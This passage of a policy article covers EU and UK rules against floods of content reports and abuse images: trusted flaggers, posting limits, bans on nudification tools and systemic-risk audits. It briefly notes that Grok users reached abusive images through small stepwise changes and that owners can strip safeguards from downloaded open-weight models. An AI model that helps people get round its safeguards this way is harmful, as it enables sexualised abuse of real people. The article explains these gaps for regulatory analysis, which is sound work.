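Platforms seem much stricter about appeals. Maynard counted 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded appeals, nearly all of them at YouTube. That figure is doubtful, because Google said in its previous report that YouTube does not restrict users' ability to appeal. Google also listed 114,362 blocked appeals about YouTube advertisements in that report, so the later total may count blocked appeals rather than suspended people.

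Article 23 figures are a poor guide to enforcement in general. The article also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and Facebook reported no such suspensions either. But in the same six months, Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the European Union under its own rules, mostly for what it calls "account integrity".

The suspension rule works against careless bulk senders. For example, it would have stopped Enforcity, which kept sending Automattic useless copyright notices under the same name. Someone planning a volume attack would avoid suspension by spreading the notices over many names and using AI to make each one plausible.

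### Trusted flaggers

The DSA also requires platforms to handle notices from "trusted flaggers" first. National regulators award this status to organisations that can show expertise in a type of illegal content, independence from platforms and accurate reporting. They can withdraw it from organisations that send bad notices.

Point de Contact, a French hotline, shows how much work a flagger can save platforms. It received 122,317 reports in 2025 and classified 45,086 pieces of content as illegal, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact publishes 2025 Transparency Report*. It sent 29,640 notifications, and 97% led to removal. For child protection content the rate was 99.88%, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact Transparency Report 2025*. For non-consensual intimate images (NCII) it was only 64%, so more than a third of those images were not removed despite priority treatment.

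A flagger can also spare victims from dealing with each platform themselves. e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) describes how France's first trusted flagger combines reporting with a national helpline, 3018, for young people facing harassment and other dangers online.

So far, trusted flaggers account for a tiny part of the load. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the official figures of eight large social networks for the second half of 2025. The networks reported about 3,500 actions prompted by trusted flaggers and 1.15 million prompted by everyone else. Google received 28 notices from trusted flaggers in the first half of 2025. These counts may be too low, since one flagger told researchers it had sent dozens of reports but could find fewer than ten in the EU's public database.

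That complaint comes from *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026), a study based on interviews with people at seven of the 46 organisations then accredited. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application, which took six or seven months. Accreditation brought no extra money, and several organisations fitted the work around their staff's other duties.

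Platforms also limited how many links the flaggers could report at once. Meta accepted 20 at a time, so a flagger with 600 links had to file 30 reports. Another platform accepted ten, through a page that expired after an hour. One platform required a staff member's personal phone number to open an account. The sample is small and the researchers did not interview any platforms, but there seems to be little reason to give an organisation that a regulator has already vetted the same kind of cap as an anonymous user.

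An attacker could try to deceive a trusted flagger with false evidence, or a partisan group could seek trusted flagger status. Some legal scholars also worry that public authorities could use the status to get lawful speech removed. The European Commission is preparing guidelines on flaggers who misuse their position, according to its page *Trusted flaggers under DSA*. Victims whose problem no accredited organisation covers are the most likely to lose out, because every priority notice pushes their own notices further back.

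### Limits on uploaders

Posting limits work like caps on reports. If each account can post ten pictures a day, someone who wants to post 10,000 a day needs 1,000 accounts. Such limits helped email providers reduce spam from infected home computers. They work best when accounts are as hard to get as internet connections, and worst when anyone can open a new one in a minute.

A limit can also block honest people who post a lot, such as a photographer uploading a wedding album. Meta tries to catch such mistakes by first running a new limit without enforcing it. Software records what the limit would have blocked, and human reviewers check whether blocking it would have been right. After launch, engineers track how many appeals are filed and how many succeed.

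Some platforms make new accounts wait before they can post. This gives moderators time to find accounts opened in bulk, but a patient attacker can plan around it. An attacker who opens 100 accounts every day will have another 100 usable accounts each day once the first waiting period is over. The delay is harder on a newcomer who has just witnessed an event and wants to post a video of it.

Google sometimes stops accepting Maps contributions about a place, an area or a category of places, during a spike in abuse or when it expects one. An attacker can't get around this with extra accounts, because nobody can post. But a business that wants to stop bad reviews could benefit from a flood that leads Google to block new reviews of it.

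Reducing a post's reach is gentler than removing it, so platforms can do it on weaker evidence, but they may also make more mistakes. In the first half of 2025, when users complained about the removal of an ordinary post, Facebook reversed the decision about 35% of the time. When they complained about the demotion of a post in feeds, it did so about 56% of the time, excluding posts that fact-checkers had rated false. For posts rated false, the rate was under 5%. The figures cover only decisions that users complained about, but they suggest that many demotions were mistakes or at least hard to defend.

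Platforms that limit the reach of AI-generated posts also have the problem of recognising them. In Birchall (2026), *Businesses are declaring war on AI slop*, a privacy executive who is not a native English speaker says detectors frequently flag her writing as AI-generated. She thinks people who are neurodivergent or write in a formulaic style face the same risk. A hidden mark added by the AI tool would be a fairer basis for a limit than writing style. EU law now requires AI companies to add such marks, but a person running a modified model at home can leave them out.

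### Rules for the makers of image tools

A rule for toolmakers can reduce the number of images that platforms have to review. A single company controlled Grok when it produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days. A reliable safeguard in the tool would have been more effective than correctly removing 1.8 million images, because the images would never have existed.

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Status |
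|---|---|---|
| UK | Crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made for generating CSAM | Enacted in 2026, but not in force in late August |
| UK | Crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images | Enacted in 2026 |
| EU | Ban on AI systems that generate NCII or CSAM, under certain conditions | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| US, federal | Take It Down Act, which covers publication and removal but not tools | In force |
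| Minnesota | Ban on "nudify" tools | xAI has gone to court to block it |

Britain's first offence carries up to five years in prison. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines a "thing" made for generating CSAM to include programs, electronic files and online services. It provides defences for people who prevent or investigate crime, for the intelligence services and for work on behalf of Ofcom. An independent safety researcher would presumably have to rely on the first of these. The second offence, summarised in Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*, targets apps that digitally undress people in photographs.

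Both British offences depend on what the tool was made or adapted for, so they do not seem to cover a general image model that can produce abuse images but was built for other purposes. The Internet Watch Foundation wants binding rules that force companies to build systems nobody can use to make such images, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The government could move in that direction by extending Online Safety Act duties to AI services, a power it now has according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*.

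The EU's ban goes further. It is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and was not in the Commission's original proposal for amending that law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the ban covers a provider if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if this result is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider has not taken adequate technical measures to prevent it. The second condition can apply to a general image generator or a chatbot like Grok.

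Much will depend on how regulators interpret those words. Many Grok users reached an abusive image through a series of small changes, so a safeguard that blocks only the obvious request may not be adequate. The ban on intimate images also covers only pictures that show intimate parts or sexual activity, so it would probably exclude many of the bikini pictures that humiliated women on X, as the American law does. If providers block too much in response, they will turn away artists and health educators who want lawful pictures of the human body.

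The ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, so there is no enforcement record to judge it by. Cuatrecasas says the EU's AI Office will be solely responsible for supervising AI systems built into the largest platforms. This should prevent 27 national regulators from repeating the same investigation, but one office will have to do all the work.

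The United States seems to have no federal ban on the tools themselves. In May, the Federal Trade Commission warned "nudify" companies about missing removal processes, not about the service itself. The government would also have to convince the courts that a broader ban does not restrict lawful speech, which is likely to be easier for fake pictures of real people than for wholly invented ones.

### Models that people have already downloaded

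An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained file, so anyone can run it on their own computer. Stable Diffusion, which Steven Anderegg used to make his images, is an example. A company can quickly add a safeguard to its own chatbot, but not to copies of a model on other people's computers, and users can remove any safeguards that came with the file.

The AI Act does little about someone who generates images at home, because its rules for users do not cover personal, non-professional activity. Criminal law may still apply, but police have to find each offender separately.

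Lawmakers have more influence over the sites that distribute these models and the small add-on files that specialise them. Under the British Act, a site that unknowingly hosts a tool made for generating CSAM commits no offence if it promptly removes the tool after learning of it. This is notice-and-takedown again, and it has the same limits. People can upload the file elsewhere, and the host may struggle to tell what a file is for.

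Even an incomplete ban can protect many victims, though it may do little to reduce the overload on police. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people use an app to make ten fake nudes a month each, and 50 people make 1,000 a month each on their own computers. If none of the app's users switched to another tool, closing it would stop 95% of the people making the images, many of whom may be targeting a classmate or colleague. But it would eliminate only 17% of the images, leaving police with 50,000 a month to examine.

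### Judging the system instead of each item

Another way to avoid a backlog is to regulate how platforms work. The DSA requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, reduce them and submit to independent audits. Britain's Online Safety Act imposes similar duties and also covers many smaller services. A regulator can then ask why a site lets new accounts post 1,000 pictures an hour, and it doesn't have to examine any of the pictures to do so.

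Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover under the DSA, and 10% or £18 million, whichever is greater, under the British Act. The first fines had little to do with floods. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, and the operator of a "nudify" site £50,000 for failing to check users' ages. Such failures are easier to prove than a badly designed removal process. The Commission's investigation of X over Grok's images is a more relevant test.

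Regulators also have queues of complaints. A regulator can find a pattern without resolving every complaint, but someone still has to read them all. Germany's complaints portal for the DSA received 3,321 submissions in 2025, up from 884 in 2024, a shortened reporting year, and 2,033 of the 2025 submissions concerned possible violations, according to heise online's *DSA Report*. MLex's *German regulator received 2,000 digital services law complaints in 2025* (2026) reports that Germany passed most of these to Ireland, where many large platforms have their legal representatives, and opened 26 investigations itself.

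The main objection to these duties is that a process that looks good on paper can hide failures in individual cases. A platform that decides 99% of a million removal requests correctly would probably satisfy most auditors, but it would still get 10,000 requests wrong. The EU's first official report on systemic risks, published in November 2025, gives this objection some support. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*, the report listed nearly every major failing attributed to platforms, yet judged their countermeasures generally effective.

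Maynard found that platforms reversed 39% of the 45.3 million decisions for which they disclosed the result of an internal complaint. Rulings by independent dispute bodies do not bind platforms. In the first half of 2025, Google reported implementing none of the rulings against it, and Facebook reported implementing the decision in 32% of disputes. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, says that in most cases about suspended accounts, platforms do not provide the content it needs to review their decision. Some of the rulings against platforms may therefore reflect missing evidence rather than a wrong decision.

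Regulators also cannot rely on the platforms' statistics. Trujillo and colleagues compared each platform's own report with the records it had sent to the EU's public database. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions in response to ordinary notices, but the database contained 1,755,538. X reported 388,095, but the database contained none. X also sent almost no records for the first 56 days of the period.

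Regulators could check individual cases without reading all of them by sending test reports, as researchers did in the 2024 audit of X. They could test every large platform several times a year, including during a surge. A few hundred test reports would reveal a serious failure whether the platform received 10,000 requests that month or 10 million.
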